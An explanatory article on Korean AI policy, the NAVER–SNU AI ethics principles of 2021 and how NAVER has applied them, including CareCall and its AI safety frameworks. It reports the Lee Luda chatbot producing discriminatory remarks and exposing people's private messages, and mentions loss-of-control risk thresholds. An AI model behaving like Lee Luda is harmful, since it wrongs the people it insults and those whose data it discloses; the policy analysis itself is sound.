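# Im Yong on AI policy and corporate AI ethics principles in Korea

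## Im Yong, SAPI and Korean AI policy up to 2021

Im Yong (임용) is a South Korean law professor at Seoul National University (SNU) who specialises in competition, consumer protection and data law. Im has led research on AI policy since 2017 and directs SNU's AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a research group that works with government and industry. Im publishes in English as Yong Lim, and SNU lists the same career under the Korean name.

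Im's work on AI includes a set of ethics principles that SAPI drew up with NAVER, the company that runs Korea's most used search portal, and that the two published in February 2021. Im has also written about how Korea should legislate for AI. The country's framework law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Both lines of work concern how far a state can leave companies to set and enforce their own rules, and when it has to impose legal duties and penalties. In 2020 the Korean government clearly preferred self-regulation. Within weeks of the government putting that preference in writing, a scandal over a chatbot called Lee Luda gave critics a reason to doubt it.

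### From competition law to AI

Im earned a first law degree at Seoul National University in 2008, then a master's degree (2010) and a research doctorate (2017) at Harvard Law School, according to Seoul National University's faculty page, *Lim, Yong*. Before entering academia, Im practised at the Seoul law firm Kim & Chang. Im's doctoral dissertation, listed in Competition Policy International's *Yong Lim* as *The Rules of the Game in a New World*, dealt with antitrust and digitised personal information. A company that gathers personal data on a large scale, such as a search portal, can fall under both antitrust law, which governs market power, and data protection law, which governs what companies do with information about people.

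The university appointed Im assistant professor in 2015, two years before Im completed the doctorate, and associate professor in 2019, the title its faculty page still gives. Im also served the Korea Competition Law Association, first as director of international affairs and then, from 2019 to 2021, as executive director. Im belongs to the Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy at the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose AI principles many countries have used as a model. The OECD's short profile, *Yong Lim*, mentions publications on digital platforms, data ownership, data portability (users' ability to move their data between services) and privacy. According to the profile, Im has also contributed to government policy on digital competition and helped industry set up safeguards for AI and extended reality (virtual reality and related technologies).

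Im studies regulation, advises the policymakers who make it, and helps companies that are subject to it. This is common among technology lawyers, but it matters when reading Im's work with NAVER and writing on legislation, where policymakers and companies have different interests.

### SAPI

SAPI is part of the university's Center for Law and Economics. Im has directed SAPI since 2017, and the OECD calls Im a co-founder. The OECD's *Haksoo Ko* lists Haksoo Ko, another law professor, as co-director. Competition Policy International also calls Im co-director, so the two evidently shared the post for a time. Ko holds a law degree and an economics doctorate from Columbia University, practised in New York and Seoul, and teaches law and economics, data privacy and AI law. Ko later left to chair the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, and returned to the university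 in October 2025 after a three-year term, according to Ko's *Initial Principal Investigator’s Message*.

The group gives advice and also publishes jointly with companies. After releasing the 2021 principles, SAPI and NAVER issued a report later that year on how they had written them. SAPI's most visible regular activity is the Seoul AI Policy Conference. It has brought Korean and foreign experts together since 2017, according to the SNU Center for Trustworthy AI's *SEOUL AI POLICY CONFERENCE 2025* (2025). That centre, which started work in 2022 with Ko as its first principal investigator, was SAPI's partner for the conference of 21 August 2025. According to press headlines the centre collected, the theme was coexistence in the age of AI, and the topics included the use of AI in courtrooms.

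The 2026 conference, on 16 and 17 June, was larger. Im organised it with Eun-Ju Lee, a professor of communication at the university, and Ko co-hosted it with Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Its title was "Frontier Issues in AI Governance: Agents at the Gate", where "agents" are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *AI and the DMZ*, a speaker's account of the two days, Robbins counts 15 sessions, on subjects from health care and central banking to energy supply and national security, and reports a general view that the conference was the best attended in the series so far. Im held a public conversation with the American policy analyst Gregory Allen about semiconductors and what national sovereignty means in AI. The subject was less abstract because Robbins and others at the conference had lost access to Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude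 models, a few days earlier.

Companies take part as well as academics and officials. Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim speaks at Seoul AI Policy Conference* lists a speaker from LG AI Research, the research arm of the Korean conglomerate, and four from American universities on a panel about open data and open models.

SAPI's ties to industry raise the question of who funds it, but the university's and the OECD's profiles of its directors name no funder. In May 2021, three months after NAVER's ethics principles appeared, NAVER and the university agreed to set up a joint centre for research on very large AI models, with about 100 researchers from both sides. Kang, in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Massive AI Joint Research*, puts the investment at several tens of billions of won over three years (ten billion won is very roughly eight million US dollars). The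 centre was meant to build better Korean language models, and NAVER's partner was the university as a whole, so the agreement is not evidence that NAVER funds SAPI. But it gave SAPI's host institution a large financial tie to NAVER soon after SAPI had helped write the company's principles. Ko has also received a Google Faculty Research Award, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists among Ko's personal academic honours.

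### A government that preferred self-regulation

Korean officials were writing ethical guidance, first for robots and then for AI, long before the country had a framework law on AI. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, trace the history back to 2007, when the government, with a law on intelligent robots about to take effect, drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in the hope of giving the robot industry a sound footing for growth. It never adopted the draft. Most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public seldom met them, and interest faded. (The third of these authors is Im, so this is partly a participant's history: SAPI helped to write one of the company codes that the article describes.)

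The Korean public became interested in AI in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at go, a game many people had thought too complex for a machine to master at that level. The result shocked Koreans, but on the whole it made them more enthusiastic about the technology. A policy master plan followed in December 2016 and named an ethical and legal framework as one of its main tasks. In 2018 the science ministry and two partner bodies issued the country's first official AI-related ethics principles for developers, providers and users, under the headings of publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Policy still focused mainly on growth. Officials grouped data, networks and AI together as the core of industrial strategy, and worried that early regulation would stifle all three.

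Park and colleagues acknowledge that whether it would have done so is disputed. Rules raise costs and discourage risk-taking, but they can also make customers trust a product enough to buy it. Which effect is stronger depends on the country and the market.

In December 2019 the government announced the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, its first initiative to deal specifically with AI's effects on society. The strategy called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with those of other countries but did not specify their content. An expert group then compared existing principles from Korea and abroad, wrote a draft and spent a year gathering opinions on it. The government released the resulting Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Ethical Standards in the name of all the ministries on 23 December 2020, at a plenary meeting of the presidential committee in charge of AI policy.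 The standards have no legal force and consist of three basic principles and ten key requirements, which apply from the development of a system through to its use.

Most of its content was similar to what governments and companies elsewhere had already published, but its stated aim of "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors" was unusual. The government wanted to avoid constraining research and industrial growth or unfairly burdening companies in their pursuit of legitimate profit. It is a little odd for an ethics document to name industry growth as a primary goal, and Park and colleagues take this as a sign of a "promote-first, regulate-later approach" that has run through Korean policy since. A follow-up strategy in May 2021 took the same approach, with education, a self-assessment checklist for developers and users, and a public forum for debate.

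International commitments did little to push Korea away from self-regulation. A Korean chaired the group of more than fifty experts that drafted the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and Korea was a founding member of the partnership that countries set up in 2020 to put them into practice. But these agreements are voluntary, so a government that favoured self-regulation could sign them without changing its policy, and could use its role in the discussions to question imposing strict duties on industry early.

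Under self-regulation in Korea, ministries still steer companies through incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks, and have begun to issue handbooks on trustworthy AI for particular industries. The approach had critics outside government. In November 2020, a month before the ethical standards came out, the Consumers Union of Korea published a consumer bill of rights for the age of AI. Its eight principles included relief for people harmed by AI systems, which is hard to guarantee through voluntary codes alone.

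### The company codes

Some large companies had started work on AI ethics principles before the government finished its own. Kakao, which operates the country's leading messaging app, announced an Algorithm Ethics Charter in January 2018, the first formal policy of its kind in Korean industry. Samsung Electronics followed in 2019 with principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, and wrote detailed internal guidelines for applying them. NAVER introduced its principles in February 2021. SK Telecom, the largest mobile carrier, adopted seven values in May 2021, and LG published five principles in August 2022.

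A list of values commits a company to very little until someone has the job of checking products against it, and most later developments in these codes involved setting up such checks. Kakao created a Technology Ethics Committee to assess its services for risk. SK Telecom turned its seven values into a checklist for each stage of a product's life, and in January 2024 announced a governance system with defined roles and a dedicated organisation. LG AI Research set up a task force to look for ethical problems during development, and a working group with ten LG affiliates to write guidelines suited to each. All of these bodies are internal, so each company decides whether it has kept its own rules.

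Park and colleagues attribute the similarity between the company codes and official guidance to government influence. That is plausible for the later codes, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. Kakao and Samsung published their codes before the standards of December 2020, and those standards drew on both private and public examples from around the world, so the government may have borrowed some ideas from companies.

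### The Lee Luda case

In the same month the government published its standards, the start-up ScatterLab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female college student. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month.

The chatbot's design explains much of what followed. ScatterLab had trained a language-understanding model on real conversations. When a user typed a message, the model searched a database of sentences that women in their twenties had written in actual chats and returned one that seemed to fit, rather than composing an answer. Every reply was therefore a message a real person had written to someone else, including any prejudices or private details it contained.

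The chatbot soon produced discriminatory remarks, including ones about gender, and disclosed people's personal data without their consent. ScatterLab suspended the service and then, as the controversy grew, scrapped the model.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, which Ko did not chair until 2022, opened an investigation in January 2021. In April it fined ScatterLab and ordered corrective measures. It found that the company had collected user IDs and messaging-app conversations through its other services without proper consent, then used them to train the model and fill the database.

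One exception in the law might have covered this. Since a 2020 amendment, the Personal Information Protection Act had allowed companies to process pseudonymised data (data with the identifying details removed or replaced) without consent for scientific research. The commission decided that neither the training nor the retrieval of replies qualified. ScatterLab had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations, and sending whole sentences from private chats to the public through a chatbot was not scientific research.

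ScatterLab then rebuilt the product. Early in 2022 it announced ethics principles, a privacy policy and rules for dealing with abuse. During beta tests it added a model to detect abusive conversations and a system of penalties for users. The company reported that the test version was 99.78 per cent non-toxic on average. If that is a share of replies, about one in 450 was still toxic by the company's own definition. Lee Luda 2.0, released to the public in October 2022, generates its answers word by word and no longer retrieves other people's sentences. Park and colleagues think this design has a better chance of meeting the research exception.

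This was the first time Korean authorities had treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law, but the breach was of data protection law. The findings against ScatterLab concern consent and pseudonymisation, not the discriminatory remarks that had caused much of the outcry. A company that had properly licensed its conversations would have avoided these findings even if its chatbot had been just as offensive. The main safeguard against such remarks was still whatever the company had chosen to promise.

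Civic groups, the government and companies drew different conclusions from this. In May 2021, a month after the decision, 120 civic groups called on the government and the National Assembly for AI policies and laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. The government began to emphasize trustworthiness more but still preferred flexible self-regulation to early legal duties. Large and small companies re-examined their practices, mostly individually and without a common industry code. NAVER had published its principles with SAPI on 17 February 2021, while the commission's investigation of ScatterLab was still open.

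## How NAVER and SAPI wrote the 2021 AI Ethics Principles

NAVER had a draft of its principles in November 2020, a month before ScatterLab released the chatbot Lee Luda, so it did not start writing them in response to the chatbot, although the timing may suggest it did. NAVER and SAPI described how they wrote the principles in the *NAVER-SAPI AI Report*, which NAVER published in Korean on 29 November 2021. The English edition, released a year later, devotes six of its 38 pages to ethics and most of the rest to NAVER's uses of AI in translation, shopping, maps and robotics. Both editions are NAVER and SAPI's own account, so they are good evidence for dates and stated reasons but weaker evidence for how much anyone disagreed.

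### The drafting, 2018 to 2021

NAVER began working with SAPI in 2018. At first its staff mostly listened at SAPI's annual conference and seminars, where speakers discussed AI's effects on growth and jobs and the policies other countries were adopting. NAVER concluded that it should explain its view of AI publicly. It also decided to address only problems that developers actually face, because it thought science fiction influenced much of what the public believed about AI.

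In early February 2020, SAPI gave NAVER a reference draft based on precedents from around the world. It advised NAVER to first identify the values it had consistently cared about, build the principles on those, and listen to stakeholders inside and outside the company so that the public could trust the result. Agenda Research, NAVER's department for industry and policy research, then compiled the company's business philosophy and its past public statements about its AI, and reviewed them with SAPI. This review became the foundation of the Principles.

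NAVER's technical leaders reviewed the joint draft in November 2020 and discussed it several times. NAVER and SAPI revised it at the end of the year. In early January NAVER asked its executives to nominate staff who could give an expert opinion, and on 3 February 2021 the nominees, who came from many departments, met SAPI online. The English edition calls this a company-wide meeting, although attendance was by nomination. According to the Korean edition, the purpose was to find out whether the text needed additions or changes before it became final. Neither edition mentions any resulting change. On 17 February, NAVER and SAPI presented the Principles at a public webinar.

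ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper that covered the webinar, also reported that NAVER's discussions had begun before the Lee Luda affair. In NAVER's *The Agenda Research team* (2022), an interview with the department, staff cited public controversy over hate speech and discrimination by AI as a motive but did not name a product. Lee Luda, a chatbot released in December 2020, cannot have prompted work that started in 2018. It may have affected the last revisions or made publication more urgent, but NAVER and SAPI do not credit it with any influence.

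### Why "reliable" disappeared

The report describes only one change to the draft in detail. The November version had a clause titled "Designing a reliable and safe service". According to the Korean edition, the drafters had followed foreign precedents and used "reliable" to mean that an AI model should behave stably. But the Korean word they chose, *sinroe*, also means trust, so readers could take it to mean trustworthiness, the overall goal of a code of AI ethics.

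This led to two objections during the review. The Principles were meant to communicate with the public, so a word that people would understand in different ways was a poor choice. It was also odd to list the purpose of the whole code as one item in a single clause. After talks with SAPI, NAVER changed the title to "Accounting for Safety in Service Design".

In the English edition's less detailed explanation, "reliable" was there only to emphasise "safe". If so, NAVER lost nothing by cutting it. If the Korean edition is right, it lost a commitment that its models would work consistently. The only partial replacement in the other four principles is a general promise, in the first, to keep improving the technology. The Korean edition explains the intended meaning with a clearer word, *anjeongseong* (stability), which the drafters could have used in the clause itself. But that word differs from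 the Korean for "safety" by one consonant, so it might also have caused confusion.

The loss matters for ordinary products. In June 2020 NAVER supplied a face recognition system for TOEIC Speaking, an English test that many Korean employers use in hiring. The system compares a webcam picture of the candidate with their registration photograph. NAVER says the system is at least 99 per cent accurate, which could still mean one error in a hundred checks. If it failed to recognise a candidate, the service would be unreliable but not physically dangerous, and it would be discriminatory only if the errors affected some groups more than others. The November title would have covered this case, but the final clause covers it only if "harm" is read broadly.

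### The preamble and the five principles

In the preamble, NAVER promises to make advanced AI an everyday tool that anyone can use easily, and to keep offering users "new experiences of connectivity". It then commits everyone at the company to the principles that follow, including, as ETNews noted, staff who use AI in planning or marketing as well as developers. The English version uses the verb "respect" for this commitment, while the Korean verb means "comply with". The preamble does not specify who decides whether an employee has complied or what happens if one has not.

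**Developing Human-centered AI.** NAVER will put human-centred values first when it develops and uses AI. It acknowledges that AI, like all other technology, is fallible, and promises to keep monitoring and improving it. NAVER explains that it has always built technology to make users' lives more convenient, and regards AI in the same way. But a priority only means something if other things rank below it, and the clause does not mention any, such as revenue or an early release. The clause also gives little help when people's interests conflict. For example, a shopper may want the cheapest product at the top of the results, while a small seller wants to be seen at all.

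Under the principle "Respecting Diversity", NAVER "will endeavor" to keep its AI from discriminating "unjustly" against anyone, whether or not they use its services. The report justifies this partly by arguing that nobody would need a search engine if there were only one product or piece of information to find. That is a good reason for a portal to want many sellers and creators, but it has little to do with how an algorithm treats women or disabled people.

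A qualifier such as "unjustly" is unavoidable, because ranking things means treating them differently. NAVER explains unjust discrimination as discrimination without reasonable justification, without saying who judges the justification or by what standard. LG's principles (2022) also prohibit only "unjust" discrimination, but they name sex, age and disability as examples, which gives developers some idea of what to check for.

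The word "endeavor" is harder to defend, and in this clause it appears only in the English version. In the Korean text, NAVER simply commits to developing and using AI so that it does not discriminate unjustly. The English is also softer in the third principle, where the Korean "will explain" becomes "will also endeavor to explain". SAPI advised on the English version, which was meant to read naturally abroad and to be academically precise rather than literal. The report does not explain these differences or specify which text prevails.

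**Balancing Reasonable Explainability with Convenience.** NAVER accepts a responsibility to give users a reasonable explanation when they interact with AI. It will explain in terms they can understand, on request or "when necessary", and the method and level can vary with the context. NAVER presents this as its way of achieving transparency, a standard item in other codes. It says it limits explanation because too much, or explanation that is too difficult, would make a service less convenient.

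This point is fair for pop-up notices but much weaker for explanations on request, because a user who asks has already chosen to spend the time, and other users lose nothing. The clause therefore gives NAVER more discretion than its stated reason supports, most of all in deciding when an explanation is necessary for people who have not asked. Kakao's *AI Ethics* sets a blunter limit, under which Kakao explains its algorithms as far as this does not compromise corporate competitiveness. NAVER's limit at least concerns something users care about, although a company also profits when its services are convenient.

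**Accounting for Safety in Service Design.** NAVER promises to design AI services that do not harm people at any stage. This is the firmest promise of the five because neither language version uses the word "endeavor". The explanatory text is narrower and refers to AI that threatens life or causes physical harm. NAVER and SAPI confirm in the report that they chose life and physical safety as the concrete standard.

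The standard fits some NAVER services well. During the pandemic, the city of Seongnam used a NAVER system to phone people under COVID-19 monitoring twice a day and ask about symptoms, and missing a symptom could have been serious. But much of NAVER's business is search, shopping and recommendations, where people are more likely to lose money, believe something false or come across something distressing. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) kept the language about life and physical safety and added two more "protected values", economic value and the prevention of unjust discrimination. None of the five 2021 principles mentions economic loss, so NAVER seems to have found the earlier standard too narrow for its services.

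**Protecting Privacy and Data Security.** NAVER will endeavor to protect users' privacy beyond what data protection law requires, and will design for data security at every stage of a service. The report links this to "privacy by design", the practice of building protection in from the start, which NAVER says it already follows in its other services. This time the word "endeavor" appears in both languages. Since the law already binds NAVER, the privacy commitment adds only a promise to try to go further, without specifying how far. The data security commitment is firmer, because NAVER simply says it will apply such designs.

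None of the five principles is about accountability, which LG and Samsung both list among their values. In the principles, NAVER does not say who is responsible for a failure, or how someone harmed by an AI service can complain or get compensation.

### The case for a company's own principles

NAVER feared that principles with no connection to its business would become platitudes, and thought staff would more naturally follow principles based on values the company already held. It expected the general wording to become more specific through use. According to the report, if nobody could point to a case in which a principle had been applied, the principle might be too abstract for developers to use. In the Korean edition, NAVER treats the method of writing the principles and the system for applying them as more important than their content.

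NAVER therefore planned a channel, initially something like a mailing list, where staff could raise questions about a project and bring in SAPI if necessary. It also planned joint reports on cases and progress, and a programme to share its experience with start-ups that could not afford outside experts. It intended to use the cases to find where the Principles needed further clauses.

Im made much the same argument in public. At the time of the webinar, ETNews quoted Im as calling the announcement "a first step" and saying that it was more important to discuss how to put the principles into practice. Im also expected that once leading companies had made principles through trial and error, many start-ups would follow and create a virtuous cycle. In the same article, Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, went further and said that the fundamental solution to AI controversies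 was for industry to set and carry out its own principles, not for government to tighten regulation. Im did not mention legislation in the quoted remarks.

The argument from trial and error is reasonable for a technology that was changing quickly. NAVER announced HyperCLOVA, its first very large language model, in May 2021, three months after the Principles, and a detailed code written in 2020 would have missed much of what came next. But trial and error works only if somebody records the errors and changes the rules in response.

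The argument from company values is weaker. The report argues that the Principles reflect what NAVER believes, citing similar language in a speech by its chief executive, Han Seong-sook, and in the description of Project Flower, its support scheme for small businesses and creators. The similarity suggests that the values are familiar inside NAVER, but also that they seldom require the company to do anything it did not already want to do. A code is most useful when an ethical demand conflicts with a business interest.

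*The Two Values of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a Korean law journal article from April 2021, names two opposite dangers. "Ethics washing" is using AI ethics to excuse a company's conduct, and "ethics bashing" is dismissing the whole subject as abstract talk with no bearing on reality. The article traces both to a failure to balance the usefulness of AI ethics in solving the social problems that AI causes with the value of debating right and wrong whatever the result. NAVER's insistence on real cases is a sensible answer to ethics bashing, but it does little to address ethics washing because the company can choose which cases to publish.

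### A company and a university as joint authors

NAVER believed that continued cooperation with outside experts, both in writing a code and in applying it, was a new model in Korea and abroad. SAPI knew the international precedents and could tell NAVER what the public might expect of it. Its academics could also see how developers reacted to a draft, which researchers outside a company rarely can. In one small example, the two sides worked together to replace "reliable", a term from foreign codes, with one that suited Korean readers better.

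The partnership also lent the Principles credibility, but it carried risks. Having helped to write the Principles, SAPI is badly placed to judge them independently. NAVER's Agenda Research and SAPI are also credited with the report on how they wrote the Principles, and they planned to produce the later reports on their use together. No third party had a formal role in the drafting or the reporting. The problem would exist even if no money changed hands, because people tend to defend a text they helped to write and a partnership they want to continue.

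NAVER also seems to have only partly followed SAPI's advice to hear from interested parties inside and outside the company. The steps in the report involve technical leaders, nominated employees, SAPI and other unnamed outside experts, but no users, sellers or consumer groups. The public first had a recorded chance to comment after the Principles were final. A consumer organisation might well have asked for a clause on complaints or compensation, as the Consumers Union of Korea had in its bill of rights a few months earlier.

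It is impossible to tell how much of the text is Im's own work, because the report credits SAPI as a group and does not attribute any clause to a person. Im alone signs the foreword to the English edition, as director, under the name Yong Lim. In the Korean original, Haksoo Ko and Im sign it as co-directors. Ko had left for the privacy commission by the time the English edition appeared in November 2022, which probably explains the missing name. The two versions make largely the same argument, so Ko and Im share its main idea, that nobody can find a perfect answer to AI at the start and that societies have always learned to live with new technologies through trial and error. In the Korean version, they add that they describe the preparations in such detail to be open about efforts that may not have been perfect.

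### The text today

The English text that NAVER (2021) now publishes has the same preamble and five principles as the one in the report, word for word. In both versions, the fifth principle refers to obligations "proscribed" (forbidden) by law, where NAVER plainly means "prescribed". The visible difference is the name of the department in charge, the NAVER AI Safety Center, which the company set up in March 2026.

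NAVER expected to keep improving the Principles and to add clauses where cases showed a need, but more than five years later it has added none. The wording may have been general enough to last. The company widened the range of harms it looks for in its 2026 safety framework, which is a separate procedure, and left the safety clause in the Principles unchanged.

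## How NAVER has applied the Principles since 2021

NAVER ended the 2021 report by promising further reports, a programme for start-ups and an internal channel for questions. Within seven months, by June 2022, it had launched the channel as a mailing group for staff.

NAVER only partly kept its second commitment. It published a joint case study of three services with SAPI, in Korean on 30 December 2022 and in English in August 2023. NAVER had also planned a progress report on how the Principles were working. NAVER (2026) lists an "AI Safety Progress Report" among its regular publications but gives no dates for it, and a report on safety might not cover the other four principles.

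The start-up programme seems to have lapsed. In June 2022 NAVER still expected to launch it, but it does not appear in the case study or in the company's 2024 and 2026 safety frameworks. Im had predicted that start-ups would follow NAVER's example, and this was the promise that might have helped them do so.

### How CHEC works

The mailing group helps only if someone thinks to consult it. In November 2022, NAVER added a more regular process, the Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC). The date comes from *AI for people*, an article about NAVER's work published on Futurium, a European Commission website.

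NAVER's AI policy team begins consulting with the people responsible for a service, such as planners and developers, while they are still planning it. They consider where and how people will use the service and how it may affect society. The policy team points out what could be better from society's point of view, and the service team works on the product. The consultation continues through development and after launch, and NAVER also uses the cases to make the Principles more specific.

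SAPI's role is indirect. NAVER says its policy team works with outside experts such as SAPI so that the team's advice will fit real plans and development processes. NAVER does not say whether SAPI sees individual services before launch or takes part in the discussions about them.

NAVER contrasts CHEC with "unilateral inspections". Park Woo-chul, the company lawyer who has presented CHEC abroad, gives much the same reason for it as NAVER did in 2021, that principles cut off from real work become platitudes. The approach has some merit, because developers who expect to be judged have a reason to hide problems, and a design is much easier to change at the planning stage than a week before launch.

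NAVER's descriptions of CHEC leave out whether teams have to take part, who decides when a product team rejects the advice, and whether anyone can delay a launch. The company's publications are also inconsistent about whether CHEC is a consultation, which may not have a result, or an inspection, which does. *네이버의 자율규제 현황 및 검토* (2025), a review of the company's self-regulation by NAVER's self-regulation committee (네이버 자율규제위원회), lists CHEC under a Korean name that means roughly "process for checking AI service development".

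### CareCall and the five principles

The most detailed example in the 2022 case study is CLOVA CareCall, which phones older people living alone one to three times a week. It asks about meals, sleep and outings, and chats about whatever comes up. Local officials see a record of the calls, with anything worrying marked for follow-up. NAVER began testing the service in Haeundae, a district of Busan, in November 2021 and officially launched it on 30 May 2022.

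CHEC was created six months after that launch, so the case study cannot show how CHEC affects a product. It is still good evidence of how NAVER and SAPI interpret the Principles.

To build CareCall, the team wrote about 300 sample conversations by hand and had NAVER's HyperCLOVA model generate about 30,000 more in the same style. Reviewers picked out unsuitable ones to use as examples of what not to say, and people held further conversations to add variety. During a call, the system finds 20 possible replies among roughly 150,000 and checks whether each is appropriate. If none is, it generates a new reply and checks that too. Like the first Lee Luda chatbot, CareCall could reply with stored sentences, but most of its material came from a model rather than from strangers' private messages. NAVER says it used this method for privacy and speed, since generating the data was about 13 times faster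 than writing it.

Under the first principle, human-centred AI, NAVER had to address the worry that calls from a machine would make lonely people lonelier. The designers planned from the start for CareCall to listen, sympathise and ask follow-up questions. In the Busan test, older people disliked repetitive, one-sided conversations with rule-based AI but found CareCall friendly and comforting. The designers later added a "Remember" function, which summarises what people say about their health and brings it up in later calls. If someone mentioned back pain one week, CareCall might ask about the doctor's visit the next. In a beta test, people with the function found the conversations more interesting, felt closer to the service and were more willing to keep using it than a comparison group.

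To respect diversity, NAVER worked on recognising regional dialects, unclear pronunciation and ungrammatical speech. This applies the principle against unjust discrimination in a practical way, because a phone service that understands only standard Korean fails many of the people it is meant to serve. NAVER also gave the caller a kind voice but no set age or gender.

NAVER applied the third principle, on balancing explanation with convenience, when deciding how CareCall should tell users that it is an AI. A local official explains the service when a person signs up, but an elderly user may forget or start to think of the caller as human. NAVER considered having CareCall identify itself as an AI in every call but decided against it because constant reminders could spoil the emotional satisfaction users got from the conversation. Instead, CareCall explains what it is in the course of conversation,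 avoids remarks that imply it has a body, and answers questions about its age by saying that it is an AI and has no age.

The compromise is defensible but uncomfortable. If reminding people that they are talking to an AI would spoil the comfort, some of that comfort may depend on not thinking about it. A short statement at the start of each call would take a few seconds, and CareCall already uses that moment to verify the person's identity and ask for consent.

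The main safety risk is bad medical advice. NAVER followed health guidelines when it prepared the data, preferred dialogue written by people for health topics, and retrained the system when it said something problematic. The other risk is that nobody notices an emergency. The two versions of the case study differ on when the system flags a person who does not answer. In the Korean original, NAVER says this happens after two weeks in a row without an answer, but in the English version it happens after two missed calls in a row. The rules are the same for someone who gets one call a week, but someone who gets three could miss six calls before being flagged under the Korean rule. In both versions, an official checks on people who do not answer, but neither gives a deadline.

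CareCall's memory function conflicted with privacy. A caller that remembers everything is better company but also more intrusive, so NAVER kept only the general information a friendly official might recall. The company asks for separate consent to process health information and encrypts stored recordings. The limit on memory is probably the clearest case in CareCall of one principle restricting what the designers did to serve another.

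### What CareCall's users thought

By 2023, according to Futurium, CareCall was phoning about 15,000 single-person households for more than 70 local governments and medical and welfare institutions. NAVER's satisfaction figures come from a much smaller group, 99 older users in Haeundae who answered a survey between 3 and 7 January 2022. NAVER reported that 94.9 per cent wanted to continue and that nine in ten felt consoled.

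Ninety-five per cent also gave a favourable answer about safety. NAVER reported in its April 2022 press release that the calls made people feel safe from possible accidents, but in the case study that respondents thought CareCall would help if a safety problem arose. Either way, the survey measured confidence, not how often the service caught or missed an emergency. Respondents had been using CareCall for about five weeks at most, and the published results include no comparison with calls from a human.

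A paper at CHI 2023, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, examined CareCall more closely and won a best paper award. Eunkyung Jo of the University of California, Irvine, and three co-authors, two of them at NAVER, observed focus groups and held interviews with a total of 34 users, operators who monitored the calls, and developers. They found that CareCall eased loneliness, reduced the workload of public health staff and gave staff a fuller picture of each person. They also found that an open-ended language model was hard to tailor to particular health needs, and that the three groups expected different things from it.

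The paper covers only thirty-four people, so it cannot show how common any of this was, and two of its authors are from NAVER, so it is not fully independent. The system it studied used a language model from 2021, so the technical complaints are now mostly out of date. Still, the paper records disagreements between the people who made, ran and received the calls, which the joint case study hardly does.

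### Dinosaurs and COVID-19 calls

Knowledge Interactive, a search service that NAVER launched in March 2022, let people ask questions of ten animated dinosaurs. It drew its answers from NAVER's online encyclopedia and showed the source underneath, which NAVER presents as a form of explanation under the third principle. It also ran what NAVER calls a fact-check, but as described, this tests whether an answer is relevant to the question, not whether it is true.

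The team simplified the service's language because many users would be children. When asked why a tyrannosaurus had short arms, the service first gave a long answer about a desperate measure to offset the weight of its jaw and teeth. The team cut this to "It was to reduce my weight."

The COVID-19 version of CareCall, which Seongnam used, had higher stakes. If someone did not answer, it called twice more at ten-minute intervals and then emailed an official. Over two years it made 1.3 million calls for 18 local governments, including 3,037 in one day for one of them at its peak. NAVER worked with health centres to strictly control the script and deleted users' data after two weeks. The case study describes efforts to avoid missing people with symptoms but gives no figure for how many the system missed.

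These calls began in March 2020, eleven months before NAVER published the Principles, so the published text cannot have shaped the service's original design. NAVER and SAPI could still show that the service was consistent with the Principles. The service closed in March 2022 because the government changed its monitoring policy, not because of an ethical objection.

### The safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

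As language models improved, NAVER also began working on more extreme dangers. In January 2024 it set up a Future AI Center, which had about 100 people and reported directly to the chief executive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. On 17 June it published the beta version of its AI Safety Framework (ASF).

In the beta, NAVER (2024) addressed the risks of loss of control, which it defined as AI causing the severe disempowerment of the human species, and misuse, such as using AI to make biochemical weapons. It aimed to assess its most capable models for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, using computing power as a rough measure of performance. For misuse, it sorted systems by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed safeguards.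 A special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards fell into the category "Do not deploy". NAVER also said it would build the framework into CHEC.

Park presented both at an event on human rights and new technologies at the UN Office in Geneva on 5 December 2024. Im was among the participants. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* reported that SAPI co-hosted the event with Korea's mission to the UN and the Universal Rights Group, a human rights think tank. SAPI had been publishing annual reports on the subject since 2022. NAVER billed its presentation as cases of the Principles in use, but the three it names are procedures or guidance rather than products: CHEC, a 2023 guide for users of its chatbot CLOVA X, and the ASF.

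The second version of the framework, dated 7 July 2026, applies more directly to ordinary products than the first. Under it, NAVER assesses whole services, reasoning that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, and that its services now often combine several models, some from other companies. Edaily likewise describes a move from a single performance-based standard to one that includes context, use and impact.

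The assessment begins with a risk taxonomy in the form of a nine-box grid. The grid pairs each of three groups NAVER wants to protect (users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") with each of the framework's three protected values (physical safety, economic value and non-discrimination). Some boxes are harder to fill than others. For example, it is unclear what physical safety means for an ecosystem of services.

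An impact matrix then determines how much NAVER does about the risks:

| Type of service | NAVER's response |
|---|---|
| Special domain (where high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act is in use), high impact | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Safety measures before launch, suited to the service |
| General domain, broad use | Safety measures before launch, allowing for many kinds of use |
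| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Basic safety measures, then response and improvement after launch |

The new matrix has no box marked "Do not deploy". NAVER says its safety evaluations determine whether a service meets its standards, but it doesn't say what happens to a service that fails. Loss of control, the quarterly assessments and the sixfold trigger are also missing from the new text. NAVER may still apply them internally, but the older document contains a firmer commitment to hold back a dangerous system.

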